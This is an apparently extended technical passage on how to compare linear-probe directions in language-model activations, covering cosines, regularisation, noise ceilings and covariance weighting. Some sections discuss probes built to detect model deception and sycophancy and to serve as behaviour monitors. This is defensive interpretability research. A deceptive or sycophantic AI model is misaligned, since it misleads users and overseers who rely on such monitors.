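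A rough calculation suggests how much the shared data raises these cosines. It assumes that each fifth of the data adds an independent, equally large error to the vector. For logistic regression, a cosine of 0.82 between versions that share three-quarters of their data then implies a cosine of only 0.28 between versions that share none. For the mean difference, 0.99 implies 0.96. These estimates are probably too low because they start from the least similar of ten pairs. The calculation also treats the vector as a simple average over its training data, which a logistic-regression vector isn't. Still, a low cosine between weight vectors from two conditions could easily come from estimation error alone.

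### What the activation pattern leaves out

Converting the weight vector to a pattern brings it close to the mean difference, but discards most of what was particular to the probe. Mauri and colleagues point out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, and that very different weights can make nearly the same predictions. They trained two models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people, one using only a block around the ventricles and the other only one hemisphere. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. The two patterns looked very similar and covered the whole brain, including the areas that each model ignored.

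A high cosine between activation patterns is therefore weak evidence that two probes use activations in similar ways. For a labelled binary decision, the pattern usually has little advantage over the mean difference. It is more useful when labels are missing. A researcher with a probe from condition A and unlabelled activations from condition B can compute the covariance between B's activations and the probe's scores, but the result describes B's decision only if the probe works in B.

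The pattern can also be wrong. For an arbitrary weight vector,

$$\Sigma w = \Sigma_W w + p(1-p)(\delta\cdot w)\,\delta$$

and the first term needn't point along $\delta$. Suppose that the weight vector is already the mean difference $(1, 0)$ in the example with noise correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, and that the decisions are equally common. The patterns are $(1.25, 0.8)$ and $(1.25, -0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.42. Transforming the weights has taken two identical, correct vectors and made them look different.

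The covariance should be computed separately for each condition. If equal numbers of activations from A and B are pooled, and the two conditions' means differ by a vector $c$, the covariance gains the term $cc^\top/4$. This term adds a component along $c$ to each probe's pattern, which can push the cosine towards 1 or −1 for reasons unrelated to the decision.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* takes the absolute values of its patterns because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as the order of the class labels. This makes sense for a map of where activity is strong, but not for a cosine. Two unrelated vectors with independent normal coordinates have a cosine near 0, and taking absolute values raises it to about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. Coding the decision the same way in both conditions avoids arbitrary sign differences while keeping the signs.

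### Regularisation

The penalty in logistic regression does more than prevent overfitting. It also moves the weight vector from the Fisher direction towards the mean difference. When the penalty is very strong, all the weights are close to zero, the loss is almost linear in $w$, and the best direction is $\delta$ itself. A penalised version of the Fisher vector makes the path explicit:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

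At $\lambda=0$, $w_\lambda$ is the Fisher vector. As $\lambda$ grows, the identity matrix $I$ dominates the covariance and $w_\lambda$ turns towards $\delta$. For the two-dimensional examples, the formula gives these cosines between conditions A and B.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Same mean difference, opposite noise correlations | Different mean differences, same Fisher vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
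| 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.22 |

Every row uses the same data. A researcher could report almost any degree of similarity here by changing a setting that most papers describe only in an appendix.

Two identical conditions can also seem to differ if their probes have different penalties. In condition A of the first example, the vectors for $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=9$ have a cosine of only 0.83. Penalties can easily differ when the researcher tunes each probe separately. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, chose each probe's penalty from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000 by testing on questions outside the probe's training set. Separate tuning is good practice for measuring how well a probe classifies, but for comparing directions it is safer to use one penalty in all conditions and show how the cosine changes with that penalty.

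The same penalty setting may regularise conditions differently if they have different numbers of examples. Some software applies the penalty relative to the total loss over all examples rather than the average loss, so the same setting penalises a condition with 100 examples ten times as strongly as one with 1,000. Using equal numbers of examples avoids this problem.

### More dimensions than examples

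Many probing datasets have fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* builds its deception probes from 306 true facts, each used twice, once after a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest and once after one that describes it as deceptive. With a fifth of the facts held out, a last-token probe has about 490 training activations, each with 4,096 coordinates. Unless the activations have a special alignment, a hyperplane can separate 490 points in 4,096 dimensions however we label them, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the probe has found anything.

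The weight vector is also poorly determined. The Fisher formula fails because the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Unpenalised logistic regression has no solution either, since on separable data, scaling up weights that separate the classes always reduces the loss. The direction can therefore depend on when the optimiser stops. In practice, gradient descent moves towards the separating boundary with the widest margin, and the examples closest to that boundary determine it.

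Penalizing the weight vector's length makes the solution unique. It also confines the vector to the space spanned by the training activations, because any component outside that space adds length without changing the training scores. But two conditions have different training activations, which span different spaces, so part of the angle between their probes may come from which prompts the researcher collected.

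With a penalty, the loss has exactly one minimum, so two runs with different random seeds should return the same vector. If they don't, the optimiser probably stopped too early. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran their optimiser until no coordinate of the gradient exceeded one millionth. Agreement between seeds shows only that the optimiser finished, not that new data would produce the same vector.

The mean difference avoids these uniqueness problems because it always exists and has no settings. It still has sampling error, which can be large when there are many dimensions, and a few high-variance coordinates can dominate it.

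### Standardising the activations

To keep high-variance coordinates from dominating the probe, researchers often standardise first. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The probe then learns weights for the standardised coordinates, and its direction in the original activation space is

$$w_{\text{raw},j} = \frac{w_{\text{std},j}}{\sigma_j}$$

It is a mistake to compare standardised weights by cosine when each condition was standardised with its own means and standard deviations, because the same number in the two vectors then refers to steps of different sizes. Suppose that both probes have the raw direction $(1, 1)$ and that the standard deviations are $(1, 10)$ in A and $(10, 1)$ in B. The standardised weights are $(1, 10)$ and $(10, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.20, although the raw directions are identical. Conversely, if both standardised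 vectors are $(1, 1)$, their cosine is 1 but the raw directions have a cosine of 0.20. Real conditions won't usually differ this much, but a persona prompt or a new prompt format may well change the variance of many coordinates a little.

Dividing each vector by its condition's standard deviations puts both vectors back into the same coordinates, but it doesn't undo the effect of the penalty, which acted on differently scaled coordinates during training. Using the same standard deviations to standardize both conditions avoids both problems. A reasonable choice is to average each coordinate's variance over the conditions and take the square root. Pooling the activations instead would add the shift between the conditions to the variance.

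To convert a standardised mean difference back to the original coordinates, we multiply each component by $\sigma_j$, rather than dividing as we do for probe weights. In the earlier example with independent coordinates and standard deviations of 1 and 10, the mean difference and the Fisher vector are both proportional to $(1, 1)$ after standardising, so their cosine is 1, compared with 0.20 in the original coordinates. A cosine between a probe's weights and a mean difference therefore means little unless the paper states which coordinates it used.

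### Five directions for one behaviour

Researchers also have to choose how to combine the activations from several tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* varies both this choice and the type of vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, awareness of high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). It computes five vectors for each behaviour. Four are mean-difference and logistic-regression vectors, each computed once from the last token and once from all the relevant tokens. The fifth comes from a logistic-regression probe that learns how much weight to give each token, averaged over three random seeds.

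The paper aligns the signs of these five directions so that they all point towards the behaviour, then measures the cosine between every pair. It interprets low values as different directions, which is geometrically correct. But all five vectors for a behaviour come from the same examples in the same model, so a low value cannot mean that the model represents deception in two ways. It may only mean that logistic regression has cancelled some noise. A low cosine between conditions could have the same explanation unless both vectors come from the same procedure, and even then the noise may differ.

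Classification scores don't show which vector is right. On held-out deception pairs, the two all-token vectors and the learned-weight probe all had an AUROC of 1.000. On a set of role-played lies, the mean difference scored 0.654, the learned-weight probe 0.657 and logistic regression 0.706.

For sycophancy, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of formula. Sycophantic and candid replies in this dataset share a template and differ mainly in the final word, where the model repeats the user's claim or corrects it. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.976 when it used the last token and 0.928 when it used the whole reply. On arithmetic questions outside the training domains, the figures were 0.879 and 0.802. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference in the final word. If replies were longer in one condition than in the other, the dilution would be unequal, and the whole-reply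 directions might diverge even if the model treated the final word identically. Which vector steers the model best is a separate question, and the answer in this paper varied with the behaviour.

### Matching the vector to the question

Mean differences are the vectors to compare when testing whether the decision moves activations the same way in two conditions. According to Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, this works when the change follows a fixed direction and the researcher controls the other factors. To train a bird classifier not to rely on the background of a photograph, they estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. The mean difference worked better for this purpose than the probes they tried. Pairing the same bird with both backgrounds removes most of the other differences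 that would affect the vector, but few studies of refusal have such closely matched pairs.

Comparing weight vectors is useful when the question is about the probes themselves, such as whether two monitors for the same behaviour are nearly interchangeable. The comparison requires the same regularisation penalty, coordinates and number of examples in each condition. Even then, the plain cosine only loosely predicts transfer, so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* weights it by the activation covariance.

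Computing both cosines takes little compute once the activations are saved, and a disagreement between them is informative. If the mean differences agree but the weights do not, the likely cause is either that the noise around the decision differs between conditions or that there is too little data to estimate the weights. If the weights agree but the mean differences do not, something else that the probes can ignore may be varying with the decision. None of the four vectors is guaranteed to be the direction that later layers use.

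## How high a cosine could be, and how high chance would make it

Suppose the vectors chosen for two conditions have a cosine of 0.4. If probes for unrelated decisions often reach 0.4 in the same model, this is not evidence of a shared direction. But if two probes for the same condition, trained on different prompts, also reach only 0.4, the conditions may share their direction completely, because estimation error alone would keep the cosine that low. Interpreting the cosine therefore requires a floor (the range of cosines that chance would produce) and a ceiling (the cosine that identical directions would produce with the same amount of data).

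### The floor for random vectors

If two vectors in $d$ dimensions are random, with every direction equally likely, their cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. To see why, we can scale the second vector to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate, which has a mean of zero by symmetry. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and have equal expected values, so each has an expected value of $1/d$, which is the variance of the cosine. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and sets its significance threshold at three standard deviations, which is 0.108 for 768 dimensions.

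By that standard, a cosine of 0.4 between probes in 4,096 dimensions would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship. But the standard is far too lenient, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they varied equally in 100 dimensions and not at all in the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.1. When the variances along the principal axes are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, an effective dimension takes the place of $d$, as *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) shows in a different setting:

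$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}$$

A few unusual coordinates can greatly reduce $d_{\text{eff}}$. If ten of the 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation ten times that of the others, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 250 and the chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.06, four times the naive figure. Language models have coordinates like this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between the activations of any two tokens.

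The floor also depends on the type of vector. A mean difference that contains only sampling noise varies most in the directions where the activations vary most, so the formula applies to it directly. A Fisher vector multiplies that noise by the inverse covariance, so the variances to use in the formula are $1/\lambda_j$. In the example with ten unusual coordinates, the standard deviation then falls back to 0.016.

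### Shuffled labels and unrelated decisions

To measure the chance level without estimating an effective dimension, a researcher can shuffle the labels within each condition, retrain both probes and record their cosine, repeating this several hundred times. The shuffled probes use the same activations, penalty and scaling as the real ones, so their cosines reflect any effect these have. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, a neuroscience paper, tests the angles between its decoders' weight vectors this way.

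Shuffling the weights instead of the labels doesn't solve the problem. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* permutes one decoder's weights across neurons 10,000 times and recomputes the cosine each time. If the weights average to zero, the permuted cosines have a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, however unequal the weights are. For a language model, this reproduces the naive floor, because the permutation removes any overlap that arises when both vectors put large weights on the same high-variance coordinates.

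Estimating the cosine expected by chance takes more care with matched pairs. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the cosines between a real direction in Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates, and 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The real direction was the mean difference over 128 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples.

| Random direction | Standard deviation of cosines | Share of cosines of at least 0.5 |
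|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the full space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight directions of greatest variance | 0.34 | 8% |
| Mean difference after reversing random pairs | 0.58 | 25% |

The first two values are close to $1/\sqrt{5120}$ and $1/\sqrt{8}$. The third is so large because reversing pairs at random leaves much of the original direction in place. Let $d_i$ be the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ the direction of the average difference. After random reversals, the component along $u$ has a typical size of $\text{rms}(d_i\cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over the $n$ pairs, and the whole vector has a typical length of $\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so the cosines have a standard deviation of about

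$$\frac{\text{rms}(d_i\cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. Luo and colleagues computed 0.61 from this formula, close to the measured 0.58.

When two conditions are compared, both shuffled vectors could retain part of a direction that the conditions really share, which would make the floor too high. Reversing exactly half of the pairs avoids most of this problem, because the average difference is then added as often as it is subtracted. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16.

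Shuffled probes are also a weak standard because they have learned nothing. Probes for real distinctions may have similar directions simply because the prompts share a format or the model represents many things in the same small subspace. A researcher can test for this with a probe for a decision unrelated to refusal, such as whether the model replies with a list or in prose. The cosine between the refusal probe from condition A and the list probe from condition B is then one of the baseline values. The moral-foundations study made this kind of comparison with its non-moral concepts. The two decisions must be uncorrelated in the data, since the probes would be related if, for example, the model never refused in list form.

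### The ceiling

Even if two vectors estimate the same direction, sampling error will usually keep their cosine below 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far below by splitting the patients on one side of its comparison into two halves, estimating the direction from each half and taking the cosine between the two estimates.

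Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) show how low the cosine between two estimates of the same direction can be in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. In four models, they computed the mean difference between pleased and annoyed messages on separate halves of the topics. At the last token, the cosines between halves were 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

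A probe can classify well even when the ceiling is low. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, a probe classified 81% of Hausa messages correctly, but weight vectors from separate halves of the topics had a cosine of only 0.15. The mean differences for the same halves had a cosine of 0.61. Mean differences agreed better than weight vectors in all 23 comparable combinations of model, language and token choice, which fits the rough estimate from the fold-to-fold stability of Mehrafarin and Konstas's 150 probes. The choice of layers may have favoured the mean differences, though, because Said and colleagues chose layers by how well mean differences agreed on other topics.

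### Correcting for noise

We can use the ceilings to estimate what the cosine would be without sampling error. Write the estimated vectors as

$$\hat w_A = w_A + e_A, \qquad \hat w_B = w_B + e_B$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the vectors that unlimited data would give. Assume that the errors $e_A$ and $e_B$ average to zero and are independent of each other. They then add nothing, on average, to the dot product, whose expected value is $w_A\cdot w_B$. But they do make the vectors longer:

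$$E\|\hat w_A\|^2 = \|w_A\|^2 + E\|e_A\|^2$$

Now take two independent estimates from condition A. Their expected dot product is $\|w_A\|^2$, so their cosine is approximately

$$r_A = \frac{\|w_A\|^2}{\|w_A\|^2+E\|e_A\|^2}$$

A typical estimate therefore has length $\|w_A\|/\sqrt{r_A}$, and likewise for B. Dividing the expected dot product by these lengths gives

$$\cos(\hat w_A,\hat w_B)\approx\frac{w_A\cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}\sqrt{r_A r_B}=\cos(w_A,w_B)\sqrt{r_A r_B}$$

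The approximation works best when the error is spread over many dimensions, because the vectors' lengths then vary little from sample to sample. The same relation appears in psychological testing, where it goes back to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman.

Suppose the cosine between conditions is 0.45 and the within-condition cosines are 0.6 and 0.5. Identical directions would give about $\sqrt{0.6\times0.5}=0.55$, so the corrected cosine is $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. This is consistent with directions that are mostly the same, even though 0.45 alone looks like partial overlap.

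All three cosines must come from samples of the same size. If the researcher compares conditions using all the data but measures the ceilings on halves, the ceilings are too low. When the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a half-sample cosine of $h$ implies a full-sample cosine of

$$r = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

The ceilings of 0.6 and 0.5 would correspond to half-sample values of 0.43 and 0.33. Using the half-sample values without adjustment would give a corrected cosine of 1.19, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The adjustment assumes that error falls at a particular rate as data increases, which may not hold for a penalised probe. It is safer to train the probes for the comparison between conditions on half-samples too.

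Some corrected values exceed 1 even when the sample sizes match, because the ceilings also contain errors. Changing the ceilings in the example from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.4 would raise the corrected cosine from 0.82 to 1.01, and changing them to 0.7 and 0.6 would lower it to 0.69. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to correlations between two measures of how a network learns individual images. Within 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation exceeds 1 in magnitude. The correction works better with good estimates of reliability. In the paper's simulation with 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

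When the ceiling is negative, the correction is meaningless and there is too little data for the comparison. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets negative ceilings to zero, while Said and colleagues leave the result undefined. Leaving it undefined is better here because dividing by a ceiling of zero would not give a corrected cosine.

A high ceiling also helps when the observed value is near zero, because it rules out noise as the explanation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tests whether irrelevant context disrupts the same questions in different models. Its reliabilities on one benchmark are at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 should still appear as at least 0.22. Noise therefore doesn't explain the near-zero correlations between models.

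### What the correction cannot repair

The correction removes only random error. A confound common to every sample raises the ceiling as well as the cosine between conditions. If both conditions use "yes" to mean refusal, the direction from every half-sample includes the answer-word vector $t$, and splitting the data cannot reveal it. Said and colleagues found a clear case with sentence length. When they averaged over tokens in AfroLlama, the Yoruba sentiment directions from separate halves had a cosine of 0.943 at layer 2, far above the other Yoruba results. But the supposed sentiment direction also had a cosine of 0.997 (ignoring sign) with a direction that separated long messages from short ones.

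Regularisation causes a similar problem. A penalty alters the weight vector in the same way in every half-sample, so both halves give the same altered direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both ceilings would reach 1 with unlimited data, but the cosine between conditions could still be anywhere from 0.22 to 1, depending on the penalty.

The errors may also be dependent. If a study runs the same requests under two personas, any peculiarity of those requests affects both vectors. Suppose the true directions are orthogonal, both ceilings are 0.6 and the vectors are equally long. If the two conditions had identical errors, the observed cosine would be 0.4, and the correction would raise it to 0.67. When Said and colleagues compared messages with versions translated into English and back, all 15 cosines exceeded the calculated maximum, $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. In one Gemma model, for example,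 the cosine for Hausa was 0.89 and the maximum was 0.81.

The researcher can still match the conditions and keep the errors independent by running every request under both personas, then training the probe for A on one half of the requests and the probe for B on the other. The topics and types of request remain balanced, but no request contributes to both vectors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly uses separate samples for its main results when comparing truth directions across models, and reports comparisons on matched samples only as a control.

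### A ceiling in practice: agent memory

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen-3 8B uses a fact stored from an earlier conversation and retrieved later in the same way as a fact placed directly in the prompt. Both conditions used the same questions and facts, but one presented the facts as memory entries and the other as ordinary context. The vectors they compared contained the activations of ten features from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce part of a layer's computation using features that are mostly inactive. In each condition, the team averaged the activations for prompts with a correct fact and prompts with a wrong one, then subtracted the activations for prompts with no fact. The resulting directions come from mean activations instead of probe weights, and they describe the presence of a fact, not a decision.

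Directions from two random halves of the memory condition had a cosine of 0.942, compared with 0.736 between conditions, a gap of 0.21. At layer 34 alone, the half-sample cosine was 0.952 and the cosine between conditions was 0.548, a gap of 0.40. The split shows that even noisy estimates of the same direction can have a cosine above 0.736.

Mao and colleagues split only the memory condition, so the ceiling for the other condition is unknown. For noise alone to explain the results, that ceiling would have to be below 0.6 for the pooled features and about 0.3 at layer 34. Such a large difference in noise seems unlikely because the conditions share the same questions and facts, although it could happen if ordinary context produced a much weaker effect. The shared questions probably raise the cosine between conditions, so they don't explain the gap either.

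The evidence that the two directions have much in common is weaker. With ten features, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of at least 0.32. If most of the features become more active whenever a fact is present, the cosine between unrelated directions would also be well above zero. The paper reports neither a chance level for these cosines nor intervals around them.

### Intervals, sample sizes and signs

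The following procedure gives the cosine, both ceilings and their uncertainty from samples of the same size.

1. Fix the layer, the type of vector, the penalty and the outcome that counts as positive.
2. Find the rarest combination of condition and outcome, and draw that many examples of every combination.
3. Split the topics into two halves, keeping all versions of a prompt in the same half. Train one probe per condition on each half, giving A1, A2, B1 and B2.
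4. Take the cosine of A1 with A2 as $r_A$ and of B1 with B2 as $r_B$. Average the cosines of A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 to get the value between conditions. Repeat over about 100 random splits and average each quantity before applying the correction.
5. Draw whole topics with replacement until there are as many as before, repeat steps 3 and 4, and do this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error.

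In step 5, copies of the same topic must stay in the same half, or shared prompts will inflate the ceilings. The interval should be built around the original estimate, for example two standard errors on either side. The more common interval, the middle 95% of the bootstrap values, is too low because resampling adds a second round of noise, which lowers the cosines. If two conditions share a direction and both ceilings are 0.5, the observed cosine is about 0.5 but the bootstrap cosines centre on about 0.33. With many dimensions, the middle 95% might not even include the original estimate.

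Said and colleagues used a jackknife, which leaves out one topic at a time and so adds less noise. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time. With 15 topics, the intervals for the real data were often wide. For example, the half-sample cosine of 0.10 for Yoruba had an interval from −0.10 to 0.30.

Equal sample sizes matter most in studies with several conditions. Suppose that every condition has the same true direction and that the ceiling is 0.5 for two conditions with 100 examples each. The ceiling would then be about 0.91 for two conditions with 1,000 examples each, and about 0.67 for one condition of each size. A researcher who ignored these ceilings might describe the larger conditions as a cluster with its own representation.

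The labels should fix each vector's sign, because flipping a vector to make a cosine positive discards any evidence that the directions are opposed. Some papers convert every angle to the range from 0° to 90°, which has the same effect as taking the absolute value of the cosine. The average chance value is then above zero, at about 0.08 for random vectors with 100 effective dimensions, so the chance floor should be calculated with the same conversion as the observed result.

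### Choosing the layer

Picking the layer with the highest cosine can bias the result upward substantially. If chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a model's layers are equivalent to ten independent draws, the highest cosine will average about 0.15 even when the conditions share no direction. The same bias applies to the peak-layer cosines for refusals, discussed later.

The bias from picking the best layer can be small when the measurement is precise. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests probes at 12 layers and compares the peak accuracy with the accuracy at layers chosen on separate data. The peak was higher by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. But cosines from small samples can vary much more. Said and colleagues chose layers using ten topics, measured agreement on the other fifteen, and repeated this for 20 different splits of the topics. For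 Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the procedure selected 12 different layers, and the cosine ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

A researcher who wants to report the highest cosine across layers can choose the layer on one set of topics and compute the cosine and both ceilings on another. If there is too little data for that, the chance floor should also be based on the highest cosine across layers. The researcher shuffles the labels repeatedly, records this maximum for each shuffle, and compares the observed peak with the recorded maxima.

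## Weighting the cosine by the data and testing transfer

Even a precisely measured cosine can mislead, because it weights every direction in activation space equally. Two probes with a low cosine might still give nearly the same scores if they differ only along directions in which activations hardly vary. A high cosine might also hide a difference along the direction in which activations vary most. Weighting the cosine by the activation covariance corrects for this. Applying each probe to activations from the other condition tests directly whether it still separates the decisions.

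### The correlation between two probes' scores

The Mahalanobis cosine between weight vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in one condition. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the covariance between the two probes' scores is

$$\text{Cov}(u\cdot h,\;v\cdot h)=E\left[u^\top(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top v\right]=u^\top\Sigma v$$

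The terms under the square roots are the variances of the two scores, so the fraction is the correlation between them. Running both probes on the same activations and correlating their scores gives the same number without estimating a matrix with millions of entries.

Two probes with a high ordinary cosine can give negatively correlated scores. For example, the weight vectors $(2,1,2)$ and $(1,2,2)$ have an ordinary cosine of 8/9, or about 0.89, but a step along $(1,-1,0)$ raises the first probe's score and lowers the second's. If activations have a standard deviation of 5 along this direction and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it, the extra variance of 24 changes the cosine's numerator from 8 to 8 − 12 = −4 and each score's variance from 9 to 9 + 12 = 21. The Mahalanobis cosine, which equals the correlation between the scores, is therefore −4/21, or about −0.19.

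Comparing conditions A and B gives two Mahalanobis cosines, one using A's covariance and one using B's, and they can differ. Pooling the activations to get a single value is risky, as it is with activation patterns, because a shift between the conditions can make the two probes' scores correlate even if they are unrelated within each condition.

### Changing the coordinates

A network's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary, which gives another argument for the weighting. Suppose a layer produces the activation $h$ and the next layer computes $Wh$. If we replace $h$ with $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, the next layer still computes $Wh$, so the network's output is the same.

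To give the same scores in the new coordinates, a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$. The covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. In the Mahalanobis cosine these changes cancel:

$$(A^{-\top}u)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)(A^{-\top}v)=u^\top\Sigma v$$

Rescaling the activations can change the ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors, even when the probes' scores stay the same. For example, the weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal. If a linear map $A$ triples the second activation coordinate, the weights must become $(1,1/3)$ and $(1,-1/3)$ to give every input the same score as before, and their cosine is then 0.8. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations avoids this, because the covariance changes with the activations and cancels the effect of $A$.

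Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such a change in two small image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, but cosines between pairs of activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a digit classifier and 0.05 in a convolutional network. Cain did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In transformers, the argument depends on where the researcher reads the activations.

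Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a transformer's attention heads use only dot products between two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. Any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys, so the ordinary cosine between two directions in query space can change while the model's function stays the same. The usual method of encoding word positions restricts which changes are possible, but generally allows enough of them for this conclusion to hold.

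Most probes read a layer's main activation instead. In models such as Llama, the next component first divides that activation by its root-mean-square size. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes this size by different factors for different inputs, and no later weight matrix can undo that change. A later weight matrix can undo a rotation, but rotations leave ordinary cosines unchanged. The change-of-basis argument is therefore not a reason to reject the ordinary cosine at this location. The reason for weighting here is that activations vary more in some directions than in others.

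The invariance also holds only for a fixed probe that we carry over into the new coordinates. A probe retrained there with a penalty on its length will generally point in a different direction from the carried-over probe, because $A$ changes the relative lengths of vectors.

Mean differences need the opposite weighting, by the inverse covariance. Under a change of basis $A$, a mean difference $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$, so the quantity that stays the same is $\delta_A^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta_B$. The dot product $w\cdot\delta$ between a probe and a mean difference needs no weighting, since it is the gap between the probe's average scores for the two decisions.

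### Output-word vectors and the causal inner product

A language model has an output vector for every token it can produce. Adding the same vector $v$ to all of them can completely change the cosines between them, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If $g(y)$ is the output vector for token $y$ and $h$ is the final activation, the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(h\cdot g(y))$. Adding $v$ multiplies all these terms by $\exp(h\cdot v)$, which cancels when the model normalises the probabilities.

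*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example with the output vectors $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.8. Subtracting 0.75 from both coordinates of every output vector in the model changes these two to $(0.25,-0.25)$ and $(-0.25,0.25)$, whose cosine is −1. A different shift gives a cosine of 1. The original model and the two shifted versions assign the same probabilities to every label on every input.

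Centring the output vectors so that they average to zero removes the arbitrary shift, but cosines still don't determine which labels can be probable together. In Nielsen's centred example, two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for most probable, because a label between them is more probable whenever they are equal, while two labels with a cosine of about −0.6 can tie. A later version for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), also shows that the cosines between all *differences* of output vectors determine which rankings of labels the model can produce.

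The weight vector of a binary probe is already a difference of this kind. If we write the probe as a two-label classifier with vectors $g_1$ and $g_0$, its log-odds depend only on $g_1-g_0$, so adding the same $v$ to both has no effect. Adding $v$ does change the output vector for "yes" on its own, so a researcher checking for an answer-word confound would compare the probe with the "yes" vector minus the "no" vector.

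Differences still change under an invertible change of basis. To address this, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a weighting in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. A "causal inner product" makes the vectors for any two such concepts orthogonal. They estimate it as $u^\top C^{-1}v$, where $C$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary.

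This weighting also gives the same cosine after a change of basis, but $C$ is fixed for a given model, while $\Sigma$ comes from the activations in one condition. A causal cosine between two probes is therefore the same under every persona, even if the probes agree under one persona and disagree under another. The weighting is derived for the final layer, where dot products with output vectors determine the probabilities.

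The evidence for it is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' work appears almost everywhere, including places where it should not. Some of this is expected, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no flat geometry is adequate even at the final layer. In their account, the local weighting depends on the probabilities the model assigns, so it changes from one activation to the next.

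### How well the weighted cosine predicts transfer

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested whether the strong relationship first reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* ($R^2 = 0.98$) would hold beyond one model and one topic. They tested the weighting on 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender and eight standard language benchmarks.

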